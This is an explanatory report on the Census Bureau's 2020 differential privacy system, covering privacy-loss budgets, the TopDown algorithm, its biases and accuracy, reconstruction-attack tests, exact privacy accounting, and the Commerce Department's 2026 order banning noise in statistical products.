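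In April 2021, after more than 600 trial runs, the Bureau raised ε to 10.3 for people and 1.9 for housing (U.S. Census Bureau, *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets*, 2021). Two months later it set a total ε of 19.61 for its first detailed product, the file that states use to redraw electoral districts. In *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), it explained that it had raised the budget because users wanted better figures on tribal areas, towns, race and ethnicity, and vacant homes. The Bureau refused to make block counts nearly perfect because doing so would have made the privacy protection ineffective.

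The larger Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, with detailed tables on age, family relationships and households, followed in May 2023. The Bureau had published two demonstration datasets for it in 2022. In the first, a configuration error reversed the intended order of the housing budget's allocation across geographic levels, as the Bureau reported in *Updated 2010 Demonstration Data Metrics Reflect Correction of Inadvertent Coding Error*. The California Department of Finance's *Differential Privacy and Census Data* gives the budget for the second, and *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (Cumings-Menon, Ashmead and colleagues, 2023) gives the final budget.

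| Release | ε, people | ε, housing | ρ, people | ρ, housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, October 2019 | 4 | 2 | not used | not used |
| Demonstration, April 2021 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 1.05 | 0.045 |
| Redistricting file, August 2021 | 17.14 | 2.47 | 2.63 in total | |
| Demonstration, August 2022 | 21.97 | 29.92 | 3.65 | 6.14 |
| Characteristics file, May 2023 | 26.3 | 34.3 | 4.96 | 7.70 |

The ε values in the last row come from applying Bun and Steinke's conversion formula to the Bureau's ρ, with δ set to one in ten billion, the Bureau's usual choice. The formula almost exactly reproduces the Bureau's figures for August 2022. In 2021 the Bureau used a slightly tighter conversion, so the ε values for the two years are not strictly comparable.

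Muralidhar and Ruggles also report a rising ε, but with different values. They list 4.2, then 10.61, then 19.41, and finally 39.91 "for individual demographic data". The first two are close to the Bureau's 4 and 10.3. The third appears to be a misprint, because their own table has 19.61. The last is well above the 26.3 implied by the Bureau's ρ for people. The closest match is the August 2022 demonstration dataset, where the ρ values for people and housing add up to 9.79, or an ε of about 39.8. If that is the source, the figure also covers housing and isn't the final value.

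Their list also wrongly suggests that 39.91 replaced 19.41. The redistricting file and the characteristics file are separate releases from the same responses, so the privacy losses add up. Their combined ρ is about 15.3, not counting the Bureau's later tables on detailed ethnic groups. The critics are therefore right that the budget became several times larger, and a single ε for the latest file understates the total.

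The budget grew partly because of how the Bureau tuned the system. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, write that the Bureau mostly set accuracy goals and then looked for the smallest budget that met them, whereas the textbook approach is to fix a budget and get the best accuracy from it. Each new demand for accuracy therefore tended to raise the budget. Cumings-Menon and colleagues report that most of the feedback on the characteristics file concerned data quality, not confidentiality.

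### From the nation down to the block

The Bureau named its algorithm TopDown. It starts by sorting people into every possible combination of characteristics. For the redistricting file these are the type of living quarters, adult or child, Hispanic or not, and 63 combinations of races, which make 2,016 possible kinds of person. Across 5.9 million blocks that gives 11.9 billion cells for about 331 million people, so at least 97 per cent of the cells must be zero. The algorithm then works as follows:

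1. It counts people in every area at six levels: nation, state, county, tract, block group and block. In each area it counts them in several ways, for example by race, by adult or child, and by all the characteristics at once.
2. It divides the budget among the levels and the sets of counts, in shares that the Bureau's policy committee has approved. Everyone appears at all six levels, so the ρ values of all the levels add up.
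3. It adds noise to each count from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a normal curve restricted to whole numbers. Some of the results are negative.
4. It looks for a set of national counts that comes as close as possible to all the noisy national counts, giving more weight to the less noisy ones. The solution may not contain negative numbers. A further step turns fractions into whole numbers.
5. It does the same for the states, with the extra condition that they add up to the national solution. It then fits counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.
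6. It turns the block counts into a list of records, one per person, and ordinary software makes the tables from that list.

The counts have to be whole and non-negative because the Bureau's software builds its tables from lists of people in the last step. A list can't contain half a person or a negative number of people. Building the tables this way also makes each count the same wherever it appears within a file.

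Steps 4 to 6 use only the noisy counts and a few totals that the Bureau keeps exact. Apart from those totals, they are post-processing and use no more of the privacy budget.

The top-down order matters because noise builds up when small areas are added together. Suppose the Bureau had added noise only to block counts, with a standard deviation of 30. For a county of 1,000 blocks, the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of about 950. TopDown avoids this buildup by measuring the county directly and making the block counts add up to that result.

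The noise added to a count depends on the count's share of the privacy budget. Because state populations are exact, the Bureau defines neighbouring datasets by changing one record rather than removing it. This change can lower one count by one and raise another by one, so the sensitivity Δ is √2 and the formula ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) reduces to ρ = 1/σ². The table applies this formula to the allocations for the person tables in the characteristics file, which Cumings-Menon and colleagues publish in full. The table combines three of the eight levels that the file uses internally.

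| Level | Share of the person budget | Standard deviation of the noise in most counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 1.9% | 11.7 |
| State | 26.2% | 3.2 |
| County | 10.0% | 5.7 |
| Three levels between county and block group | 53.0% | 3.4 to 4.6 |
| Block group | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| Block | 0.2% | 30 |

A typical block has a few dozen residents, so noise of 30 leaves little usable information in its counts. Most of the file's information about a block's age structure therefore comes from the block group and from the redistricting file, which the characteristics file has to match.

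Areas that don't fit into the hierarchy are harder to measure. The Navajo Nation covers parts of many counties in New Mexico, Arizona and Utah, so the Bureau has to add up its total from smaller areas, each with its own noise. The Bureau therefore split states that contain tribal areas into two parts, the tribal areas and everywhere else, and treated each part as a separate state in the hierarchy. It also regrouped blocks so that it could add up town totals from fewer pieces. For the characteristics file, it did the same for school districts, which use the data to forecast enrolment.

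Different uses of the census data also share one fixed privacy-loss budget. Drawing districts depends on race and ethnicity counts in small areas whose final boundaries aren't yet known, while yearly population estimates depend on age and sex counts in whole counties. Allocating more of the budget to one use leaves less for the other.

### The totals that stayed exact

The Bureau left three kinds of count free of noise:

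- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units on each block, occupied or not
- the number and type of occupied group quarters, such as prisons, dormitories and nursing homes, on each block

The Bureau added no noise to state populations or to the number of housing units and group quarters, such as dormitories and prisons, in each census block. State populations decide how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. The housing unit and group quarters counts were already close to public, because the Bureau shares address counts with local governments so they can check its lists. The number of people in each home or institution still received noise.

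The differential privacy guarantee does not cover exact totals. In their paper on TopDown, Abowd and colleagues treat these totals as having infinite privacy loss and leave them out of the accounting. For example, Cumings-Menon and colleagues note that if a block has no occupied nursing home, anyone can tell from these totals that a person living there isn't in one.

The list is much shorter than in 2010, when the Bureau kept the total population and the number of adults exact on every block. Muralidhar and Ruggles write that the Bureau first promised to keep block populations exact again, but later did so only for state populations. This was probably the most visible change for map-makers, because the blocks that make up every electoral district no longer had exact populations.

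### One small block

The invented block from the reconstruction example has five residents, four White and one Asian. Suppose it has two houses and belongs to a block group with two larger blocks of 35 and 60 people. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose TopDown has already set the block group's population at the correct 100, and only the small block's count happens to receive noise. The table shows the results of two equally likely noise draws, +9 and −9.

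| | Small block | Middle block | Large block |
|---|---|---|---|
| True population | 5 | 35 | 60 |
| Noisy counts, draw of +9 | 14 | 35 | 60 |
| Fitted to a total of 100 | 11 | 32 | 57 |
| Noisy counts, draw of −9 | −4 | 35 | 60 |
| Fitted, negative numbers allowed | −1 | 38 | 63 |
| Fitted, negative numbers forbidden | 0 | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The three noisy counts have to add up to 100, and because they are equally reliable, the fit spreads the difference evenly among them. If negative counts are allowed, the two draws average to the true counts of 5, 35 and 60. Forbidding negative counts raises the small block's average to 5.5 and lowers the others to 34.75 and 59.75. A final step rounds 37.5 and 62.5 to 38 and 62, or to 37 and 63.

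The same thing happens inside the block. The true count is zero in each of the census's other five main race groups, and because counts can't be negative, a zero can only stay the same or rise. With noise of standard deviation 2, each of the five zeros would average 0.8 after a simple cut-off at zero, adding four people to a block of five. The block's total limits this increase, so the fit has to take people away from the largest group, the White residents. On average, the block looks more diverse than it is. A minority community concentrated on a few blocks tends to lose some of its count to blocks where none of its members live.

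The bias gets worse as the data get more detailed, because more cells are zero. Abowd and colleagues noticed it in the totals for areas, which were less accurate than they should have been even when the Bureau had allocated a lot of privacy budget to measuring them. They changed TopDown to fit the large totals first and then the details, without letting the details alter the totals. This reduces the bias but can't remove it.

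When the noise draw is −9, the small block ends up with no people but keeps its two houses, because the algorithm adds no noise to the number of houses. A separate run of the algorithm produces the housing tables and may report both houses as occupied.

### Swapping, suppression and noise compared

The Bureau tested several alternatives by applying each to the 2010 responses and then repeating its own attack. Abowd and colleagues' paper on that attack reports results for swapping at two rates, for suppression and for the final 2020 method. One measure is the share of people whose rebuilt record matches their original response when ages are grouped. Another covers the 3.4 million people at special risk from the attack because they stand out from their neighbours. The results in the table are for an attacker with the better outside data.

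| Protection | Rebuilt records that agree with the original responses | People at special risk whose race and ethnicity the attacker infers correctly | Share of those inferences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 91.9% | 2.30 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of housing units | 91.1% | 3.11 million | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of housing units | 62.6% | 1.57 million | 78% |
| The 2020 method | 36.6% | 0.15 million | 22% |

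Against the 2020 method, the attack is barely better than guessing in proportion to each group's share of the block. The budget increases seem to have weakened the protection a little. The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2023) reports 33.1 per cent agreement on a very similar measure under the settings of March 2022.

Abowd and colleagues write that swapping at a 5 per cent rate was comparable in accuracy to the 2010 tables, and that swapping at a 50 per cent rate was far less accurate than the 2020 method on most statistics. Of these two rates, only the less accurate one was protective.

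The comparison is somewhat unfair to swapping, though, because the Bureau's experiments did not concentrate swaps in small blocks, as the 2010 procedure had. As a result, swapping 5 per cent of homes exposed more people than the 2010 method did. Swapping between 5 and 50 per cent of homes, concentrated in small blocks, might have done better. It would probably still have failed to protect many people at special risk, since even swapping half the homes left 1.57 million of them exposed.

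Suppression would have removed too much data. The Bureau applied its 1980 suppression rules to the four main redistricting tables and found that they would have blanked out up to 83.8 per cent of the cells and up to 87.7 per cent of the block-level tables. It would then have had to withhold further cells, because a reader can recover a single missing cell by subtracting the others from the total. States can't draw districts of equal population from blocks without data, a problem that also helped push the Bureau towards swapping in 1990.

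The Bureau did not test coarsening as a separate alternative, for instance by dropping age groups from the block tables. That omission matters more now because the Commerce Department's June 2026 order banning noise makes coarsening the first choice. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that the Bureau picked differential privacy because it kept the statistics most useful among the options that stopped the attack. The test results support that ranking for the options the Bureau covered, but the figures for the 2020 method use settings from October 2022, five years after the Bureau announced its choice.

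### Districts, minorities and small places

The Bureau tuned TopDown most carefully for redistricting. The main target covered the largest racial or ethnic group in any town, reservation or similar area with at least 500 people. That group's published share of the population had to be within five percentage points of its true share at least 95 per cent of the time. The Bureau confirmed that the April 2021 settings met this target by running TopDown 25 times on the 2010 data, and it later raised the privacy-loss budget further.

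In a town of 600 where Hispanic residents make up 52 per cent of the population, a published share of 48 per cent would meet the target, even though the published figures would no longer show a Hispanic majority. The target also does not cover groups other than the largest, or areas with fewer than 500 people.

Outside researchers disagree about how well the data serve minorities. Muralidhar and Ruggles cite work by Kenny and colleagues as evidence that block counts of minorities are quite inaccurate. Abowd and colleagues cite Christ, Radway and Bellovin (2022), who found that the 2020 method was about as suitable for redistricting as swapping and protected privacy better. Abowd and colleagues also call Kenny and colleagues' conclusions erroneous, but their objection is about what counts as a privacy violation, which doesn't answer the complaint about accuracy. Before June 2021, users told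 the Bureau that racially mixed areas were coming out differently from uniform ones, and the Bureau changed its post-processing in response. This suggests that the bias was real, at least in the April version.

The noise has little effect on figures for larger areas. For the characteristics file, Cumings-Menon and colleagues report the average absolute error for several kinds of household. For households whose only children are under six, it is about 10 per state, 5.5 per county and 4.1 per tract. For same-sex married couples, it is 8.3 per state and 1.6 per tract. An error of 10 hardly matters for a state, but an error of 1.6 could matter a good deal for a tract with five such couples. The Bureau had to compute these error figures from the confidential responses, so it added noise to them too. All its published accuracy measures together used a further ρ of 0.7.

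Accuracy is lowest for the smallest blocks. The Bureau can compare the records TopDown produced with the original responses, matching on block, sex, age group, race and ethnicity. With 2010 data and the final settings, 77 per cent agreed on blocks of 1,000 people or more, 38.5 per cent on blocks of 100 to 249, and only 8 per cent on blocks with fewer than ten people. About 8 million people live on these smallest blocks, many of them presumably in the countryside. The Bureau counts the low match rate as a success, since a record that doesn't match can't expose anyone. But it makes the block table close to useless for a county planner who wants to know who lives along a particular road. Muralidhar and Ruggles note that the Bureau itself has advised against relying on the figures for single blocks.

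Some blocks are plainly impossible. Muralidhar and Ruggles list blocks with children but no adults, people but no households, households but no people, and blocks that lie entirely under water. They cite an estimate that more than 10 per cent of the data may contain inconsistencies of this kind. Most of them follow from the design:

- **Households without people, or people without households.** The person and housing tables come from separate runs, as with the two occupied houses on the empty block. Cumings-Menon and colleagues say that these mismatches are most common in sparsely populated areas, and that forcing the two runs to agree might be too much for the computers.
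- **Children without adults.** TopDown places individuals, not families. None of the rules that Cumings-Menon and colleagues list for the person tables requires a child to share a block with an adult.
- **Residents under water.** TopDown puts people only on blocks with at least one housing unit or occupied group quarters, so noise alone can't produce these. They also seem to need an error or an oddity in the address list or the map.

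The Bureau left the mismatches between population and housing counts in the data, although it could have hidden them with some loss of accuracy. It reduced their number by allocating more of the privacy budget to housing data, and in *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census DHC* it described them as a necessary part of the uncertainty that protects people. That is mathematically defensible, but simple calculations can go wrong. For example, dividing a small area's population by its occupied homes doesn't give a reliable average household size, and the Bureau had to use a different method to publish that figure.

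An independent panel convened by the National Academies concluded that the new method had substantially delayed the data, led to sizable cuts in what the Bureau published, and harmed the quality of some of the published data (National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023)). The 2020 characteristics file has about 7.5 billion statistics, compared with more than 150 billion across all the 2010 census tables, although the Bureau moved some of the 2020 tables into separate products. Publishing fewer statistics also protects people's privacy, so part of what the Bureau gave up for privacy was tables it never published.

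### Noise or post-processing?

The noise is unbiased, with an average of zero, and its size is public. Abowd and colleagues attribute the biases and the data-dependent errors entirely to post-processing. But post-processing also removes some of the noise, so the tables wouldn't necessarily have been more accurate without it. On the small block, the count was off by 9 in both draws after noise was added, and by 6 and 5 after post-processing.

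The relative size of the two kinds of error depends on the size of the count. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5, roughly the level for block groups, and a simple rule replaces negative results with zero. On average, the rule adds 2.0 to a true count of zero, 0.4 to a true count of 5, and practically nothing to a true count of 20. Nearly all the error in large state and county counts therefore comes from noise.

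For a true zero, the rule cuts the average squared error in half, and bias accounts for about a third of what remains. The bias matters more when someone adds up many such cells, because it accumulates while random errors tend to cancel. For 100 areas whose true count is zero, the unprocessed noisy counts would add up to around zero, with a standard deviation of 50, but after the rule they would add up to about 200. TopDown avoids most of this bias by fixing the totals for larger areas in advance, but that works only for totals in its own hierarchy. Someone who adds up blocks to make a new district or a flood zone may still get a biased total.

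The Bureau has published its code and the noisy counts it produced before post-processing. Researchers can therefore work with unbiased numbers and calculate margins of error, which they couldn't do with swapping because the Bureau kept the details of that method secret. Abowd and colleagues call early work of this kind promising but limited by the computing it needs, and town officials are unlikely to attempt it.

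Some of the noise was also unnecessary. The Bureau's accounting with ρ gives only an upper limit on the privacy loss. In *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, Su, Su and Wang (2026) calculated the exact loss for the characteristics file and found that the Bureau could have given the same guarantee with 15 to 25 per cent less noise variance. This would have made the typical noise in each count about 8 to 13 per cent smaller.

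## How much privacy did the 2020 census budget buy?

If the Bureau's accounting gave only an upper limit on the privacy loss, the figure it announced may be a poor guide to the protection people received. The Bureau presented its budget for the redistricting file, ε = 19.61, as one that protected people's privacy, but the definition of differential privacy allows an output at that ε to be e^19.61, or about 328 million, times as likely with one version of a person's record as with another. An attacker who initially gave a guess one chance in 331 million, roughly one in the population of the United States, could in principle end up with about even odds.

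The critics Muralidhar and Ruggles take the budget at face value and compare it with the values Cynthia Dwork suggested in 2011, such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases up to about 1.1. They also quote Frank McSherry, another inventor of the method, who said of an Apple system that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee." They conclude that the 2020 tables offer neither privacy nor accuracy.

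They made one mistake about e^ε, describing it as the odds of disclosure against non-disclosure. By that reading, an ε of zero would mean even odds of disclosure, although at ε = 0 the output does not depend on the person's record at all. In fact, e^ε limits how much an output can multiply the odds an attacker already had. An ε of 19.61 still guarantees very little, because it allows those odds to grow by a factor of up to 328 million. It is more useful to ask how far the Bureau's noise actually let an attacker's odds move.

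### One unknown record

Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the Census Bureau, use a hypothesis test to measure the privacy provided by the 2020 census budget in *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*. Their example is Jessie, a 52-year-old Hispanic Asian woman. Suppose an attacker knows the Bureau's code and every census record in the country except hers. The attacker has narrowed her record down to two candidates, the real one and that of a 60-year-old non-Hispanic White man. After seeing the noisy counts, the attacker must decide which of the two records was used to produce them.

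A false alarm occurs when the attacker concludes that the Bureau used Jessie's real record when it used the substitute. A privacy guarantee caps the detection rate at each false alarm rate. If the cap is 1 per cent at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the attacker does no better than by guessing blindly.

The attacker's best strategy is to calculate how much more likely the output is with Jessie's record than with the substitute, and to announce a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. With normally distributed noise, the evidence from all the counts combines into one number that behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 if the Bureau used the substitute and √(2ρ) if it used Jessie's record. The redistricting file has ρ = 2.63, so the second mean is 2.29. Keeping false alarms at 1 per cent requires a threshold of 2.33, and the attacker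 then detects Jessie's record 49 per cent of the time.

This calculation is an approximation because the Bureau's noise takes only whole-number values. Kifer and colleagues checked it by simulating a million sets of noise for each of the two cases, with the budget divided among the counts as in the real file, and also got 49 per cent. Even an attacker this well informed would therefore miss Jessie about half the time, although an ε of 19.61 would permit near-certainty.

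### Where 19.61 came from

Terada and colleagues reconstructed the Bureau's published ε of 19.61 from its documents and code. The Bureau had set ρ at about 2.56 for the tables about people and 0.07 for the housing table. It converted each to an ε with δ at one in ten billion, getting 17.14 and 2.47, and added the two in its press release. But ρ values add exactly under composition, so it is better to add them before converting. That gives an ε of 17.44, which appears in the Bureau's own budget document. Adding the two converted guarantees also adds their δ values, so the δ for 19.61 is two in ten billion.

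The order of addition explains only a small part of the problem. Most of it comes from converting to a single pair of ε and δ at all, because one value of ρ corresponds to a whole curve of pairs. Bun and Steinke's formula, which is slightly looser than the one the Bureau used, gives these values for ρ = 2.63:

- an ε of 18.2 with δ at one in ten billion
- an ε of 14.7 with δ at one in a million
- an ε of 9.6 with δ at one in a hundred

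The noise is the same in each case. Whoever reports one pair discards the limits that the rest of the curve would impose.

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the guarantee for the Bureau in *Consistency of Data Products and Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census* (2022). It calculated that an ε of 19.61 implies a ceiling on detection of 99.9999997 per cent at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and concluded that the formal guarantee provided "little guaranteed uncertainty" at this level. JASON knew that the conversion from ρ to ε was loose, so it also searched for the pair of ε and δ on the curve with the lowest ceiling, and reached 99.7 per cent. Terada and colleagues calculated the ceiling directly from ρ and got 69.8 per cent. JASON's conclusion was right about the published ε, but the Bureau had proved a considerably stronger guarantee.

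### Translating back to ε

Most people who follow privacy debates know ε but have no intuition for ρ. Terada and colleagues therefore propose an "operationally equivalent" ε. For a chosen false alarm rate, it is the smallest ε that, with δ set to zero, would limit detection as tightly as ρ does.

With δ at zero, the attacker's detection rate can be at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, and the miss rate must be at least e^(−ε) times the rate at which the attacker correctly stays silent. At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, a detection ceiling of 69.8 per cent is about 70 times as high, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.25. At 10 per cent, the limit on misses is the tighter one. The attacker correctly stays silent 90 per cent of the time and the minimum miss rate is 3.8 per cent, a ratio of about 24, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.18.

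| False alarm rate | Ceiling implied by ρ = 2.63 | Equivalent ε | Best attack on the actual noise | Equivalent ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69.8% | 4.25 | 49% | 3.89 |
| 5% | 94.7% | 2.94 | 74% | 2.70 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 3.18 | 84% | 2.13 |

None of these figures comes from an attack on real people. The ceilings apply to every method with the same ρ, including one that used its entire budget on questions about Jessie. The Bureau spread its budget over millions of counts, and even the best attack on its noisy counts does worse than the ceiling. That attack also assumes the attacker knows everyone else's record.

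An equivalent ε holds only at the false alarm rate it was calculated for, so 4.25 can't simply replace 19.61. Terada and colleagues recommend reporting the original ρ with a range of equivalent ε values, which runs from 2.93 to 4.25 for false alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent.

Translating ε into detection rates also undermines comparisons between the Bureau's successive budgets. A demonstration dataset from May 2020 had a total ε of 4.5, with no δ. By JASON's figures, that guarantee allowed a detection rate of up to 90 per cent at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for the final file. The Bureau raised the budget between the two releases, so the lower rate doesn't mean that protection improved. The accounting for the earlier dataset was also loose, and its ε of 4.5 measured something different from the final file's ε of 19.61.

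### How much the attacker has to know

The published budget for the later characteristics file can be used to estimate roughly how much an attacker's success depends on knowing other people's records. County counts are useful in the test only if the attacker knows nearly everyone else in the county, because uncertainty about the other residents otherwise hides the effect of one person. The table uses the person-table allocations that Su and colleagues reproduce, treats the noise as normally distributed, and assumes that Jessie's two possible records differ in every kind of count.

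| Other people whose records the attacker knows | ρ of the counts the attacker can use | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on her block | 0.011 | 1.5% |
| Everyone in her block group | 0.44 | 8% |
| Everyone in her county | 3.57 | 64% |
| Everyone in the country | 4.96 | 80% |

A neighbour who knows everybody on the block learns almost nothing about Jessie from this file's counts. The redistricting file gives that neighbour some further information that the table doesn't include. To approach the worst case, an attacker would need a nearly complete copy of the census for a county, and few people with that much data would need to attack the published tables.

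Other considerations make the guarantee weaker than 4.25 suggests:

- **Several releases.** The figure covers the redistricting file alone. For that file and the characteristics file together, ρ is about 15.3. The same normal approximation then gives a detection rate of 99.9 per cent at 1 per cent false alarms, and an equivalent ε of about 7.3.
- **Couples and families.** The guarantee protects one person's record. For a fact about two people, ρ can be up to four times as high, which raises the best attack on the redistricting file from 49 to as much as 99 per cent.
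- **Exact totals.** Terada and colleagues point out that the ceilings apply only if both possible databases have the same exact totals. If Jessie's alternative record placed her in another state, the attacker could find her state by subtracting everyone else from the published state populations.

The limit of 328 million is therefore far higher than what an attacker could gain from the redistricting file. But the guarantee for all the 2020 releases together is very weak against an attacker who knows everyone else's records.

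### Exact accounting

Even ρ overstates the privacy loss, because it limits only the overall size of the loss and leaves out the rest of its distribution. The guarantee must also cover other kinds of noise that have the same ρ but reveal more. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the ceiling on an attack's success in the first table is therefore 69.8 per cent, although the best attack on the actual noise succeeds only 49 per cent of the time.

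Su and colleagues removed this gap for the characteristics file by calculating the distribution itself. Each person in the file contributes to 80 sets of counts, ten tabulations at each of eight geographic levels. Replacing a resident of Philadelphia with a resident of Cambridge, Massachusetts, changes counts along both geographic paths, so the privacy loss is a weighted sum of 160 noise terms. The exact guarantee depends on how often that sum passes a given threshold.

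If the noise were normal, the sum would be normal too, and a standard formula would give the answer. But the probabilities for sums of whole-number noise oscillate around the normal curve, and the differences matter because the relevant probabilities are so small. For this file, a δ of one in ten billion goes with an ε of about 26.3, so errors in the probabilities must be much smaller than 10⁻²² to avoid distorting the result. Su and colleagues set their tolerance at 10⁻³⁵.

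They also had to repeat the calculation many times. The Bureau divided its budget in 43 different ways depending on location, which makes 946 pairs, and the file's guarantee is the weakest one among those pairs. An earlier method needed about 1,000 hours of processor time for each pair. The new one needs half an hour, mainly because it finds and skips the parts that contribute almost nothing.

With this method, Su and colleagues found that the Bureau could have cut the noise variance by 15.08 to 24.82 per cent, or kept the noise and reported a smaller privacy loss. The reduction is modest next to the gap between 19.61 and 4.25, but it would have improved the data, whereas a better translation of ε changes only how people understand them. The Bureau could not have used the method when it released the file in 2023, because it was not published until June 2026.

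### The known attack and the unknown ones

Defenders of the 2020 method rely less on its worst-case guarantee than on tests of the reconstruction attack that prompted the change. Once the Bureau applied the 2020 noise, that attack did barely better than guessing about people at special risk. The worst-case guarantee could still be weak, since the attack starts without knowing anyone's race or ethnicity.

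JASON cites an older test whose results look less impressive. The Bureau's attack reidentified 8.2 per cent of people at an ε of 16, compared with 17 per cent with no noise, and the Bureau did not adapt the attack to the noise. However, both figures use the Bureau's original method of confirming matches, so the results for people at special risk are better evidence.

JASON's position fell between the two camps. In an earlier study, *Formal Privacy Methods for the 2020 Census*, it judged the Bureau's analysis of the 2010 vulnerability scientifically valid. In 2022 it called the theory behind the new method sound, but it found the method's effect on disclosure risk, with the chosen settings, "not well quantified" and could not tell whether the noise was enough. It asked the Bureau to measure how well an attacker could infer the race of people who differ from most of their block, and the Bureau's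 later paper did almost exactly that.

JASON also asked for simulations of worst-case attacks, including ones that don't begin by rebuilding records. Such attacks matter more now that the Bureau has published the noisy counts it used to make the tables. JASON had warned that releasing the most detailed of these counts could make some otherwise impractical attacks feasible, even though the formal guarantee would stay the same. The Bureau's success against reconstruction from tables may not carry over to attacks on the noisy counts.

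The Bureau set numerical targets for accuracy but did not decide in advance how much success by an attacker it would accept. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), defenders of the Bureau's approach argue that any measure of disclosure risk should rest on objective criteria that researchers specify beforehand. JASON also recommended that the Bureau set standards for acceptable risk. Kifer and colleagues write that the Bureau's team based its recommendations on what different values of ρ would mean for privacy, but derived the tighter guarantees only afterwards.

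## Why was noise banned from census statistics in 2026?

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise with immediate effect. Officials say that noise makes published figures less accurate and is hard to explain, which reduces public trust. Many users of the data doubt that this is the whole reason, because the ban came amid a political campaign against the 2020 count and plans to change the next one.

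### The text of the order

Department Administrative Order 216-26 covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the GDP figures, release to the public. The "primary objective" in the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) is to give the public accurate and objective information. To protect confidentiality, the two agencies must follow this order of priority:

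1. Prefer coarsening (publishing less detail) for every product. The examples in the order are rounding, grouping and ranges.
2. Use suppression (withholding values) only as a last resort, when the law forbids coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat the product's accuracy or usefulness.
3. Never use noise infusion, which the order defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values to certain entries.

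The policy makes no exception for small amounts of noise. It also doesn't override other law, so the Bureau must still meet its duty of confidentiality under Title 13 of the US Code, but with fewer methods. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told a meeting of statisticians in August that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 had not changed. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that the Bureau still considers that the law forbids publishing anything that would let someone reidentify a respondent, including by reconstruction.

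Before an agency releases a product, its head and the department's lawyers must also evaluate the laws that apply to it. Much of the order's practical effect will depend on this review, according to *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) by the Data Foundation, a nonprofit in Washington. The foundation noted in July that nobody yet knew whether a product would need one review or a new one for each release.

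### Swapping and synthetic data

The order doesn't name particular techniques. On July 31, the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board, which clears releases, updated its guidance to say which ones the ban covers. They include differential privacy, record swapping and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the real ones) when these are the final protection on a published product. Staff may still use synthetic data for tasks such as testing code.

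Swapping exchanges real values between records, so it doesn't obviously fit a definition of noise based on adding random values. In *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, Hart (2026) quotes Michael Lachanski, a deputy director of the Bureau, explaining that academics and the Bureau had long classed swapping as noise because it changes the values in protected records.

As a result, the Bureau can't go back to the method it used in 2010. Officials said in August that the Bureau last published a redistricting file without any noise in 1980. That file had less detail on race than later ones, no count of people of voting age, and block data for only some areas. The Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* describes ten candidate approaches to protecting block populations. The order rules out at least five of them: three versions of swapping, synthetic data,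 and noise added to individual records.

Some randomness is still allowed. Probabilistic rounding, for example, turns a count of 12 into 10 four times in five and into 20 one time in five, so the published figure is right on average. Officials say this is acceptable because it leaves the underlying records intact. But the 2020 method didn't alter the confidential responses either, since the Bureau added noise to counts made from them. The distinction seems to depend more on how the Bureau classifies methods than on what they do to the published numbers. Probabilistic rounding also needs approval for each data product, and the Bureau may not use it for the 2030 census.

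### Which products change, and when

The order applies only to new products. The 2020 census tables remain public, and the Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Outside researchers working in secure federal data centres may still use noise, and so may Bureau employees who publish papers with a disclaimer that the views are their own. The table combines the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, with officials' statements at the August meeting.

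| Product | Expected change |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Demonstration data in mid-2027 for public comment, with decisions in 2028 |
| American Community Survey | Gradual transition, complete by 2029 |
| Main economic indicators | Little change, because most already rely on suppression |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for alternatives to noise |
| Job and earnings statistics built from state records | Noise continues until the Bureau updates its agreements with about a dozen states that require it |
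| Small-area income and poverty estimates | No change expected for now |

Noise makes it possible to publish job statistics as detailed as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Economic Innovation Group's *A New Threat to Economic Data* describes how these break down hiring, job losses and earnings by industry, place, age, sex, race and education.

The first visible effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, a yearly survey on subjects such as income, education and housing. The Bureau usually publishes the survey's one-year estimates in September, but on August 4 it postponed those for 2025 indefinitely. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on September 4, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order for the delay. The Bureau released the *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) on October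 29. The main estimates still cover areas with at least 65,000 people, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Embargo for the 2025 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2026), and a shorter supplement covers areas with at least 20,000.

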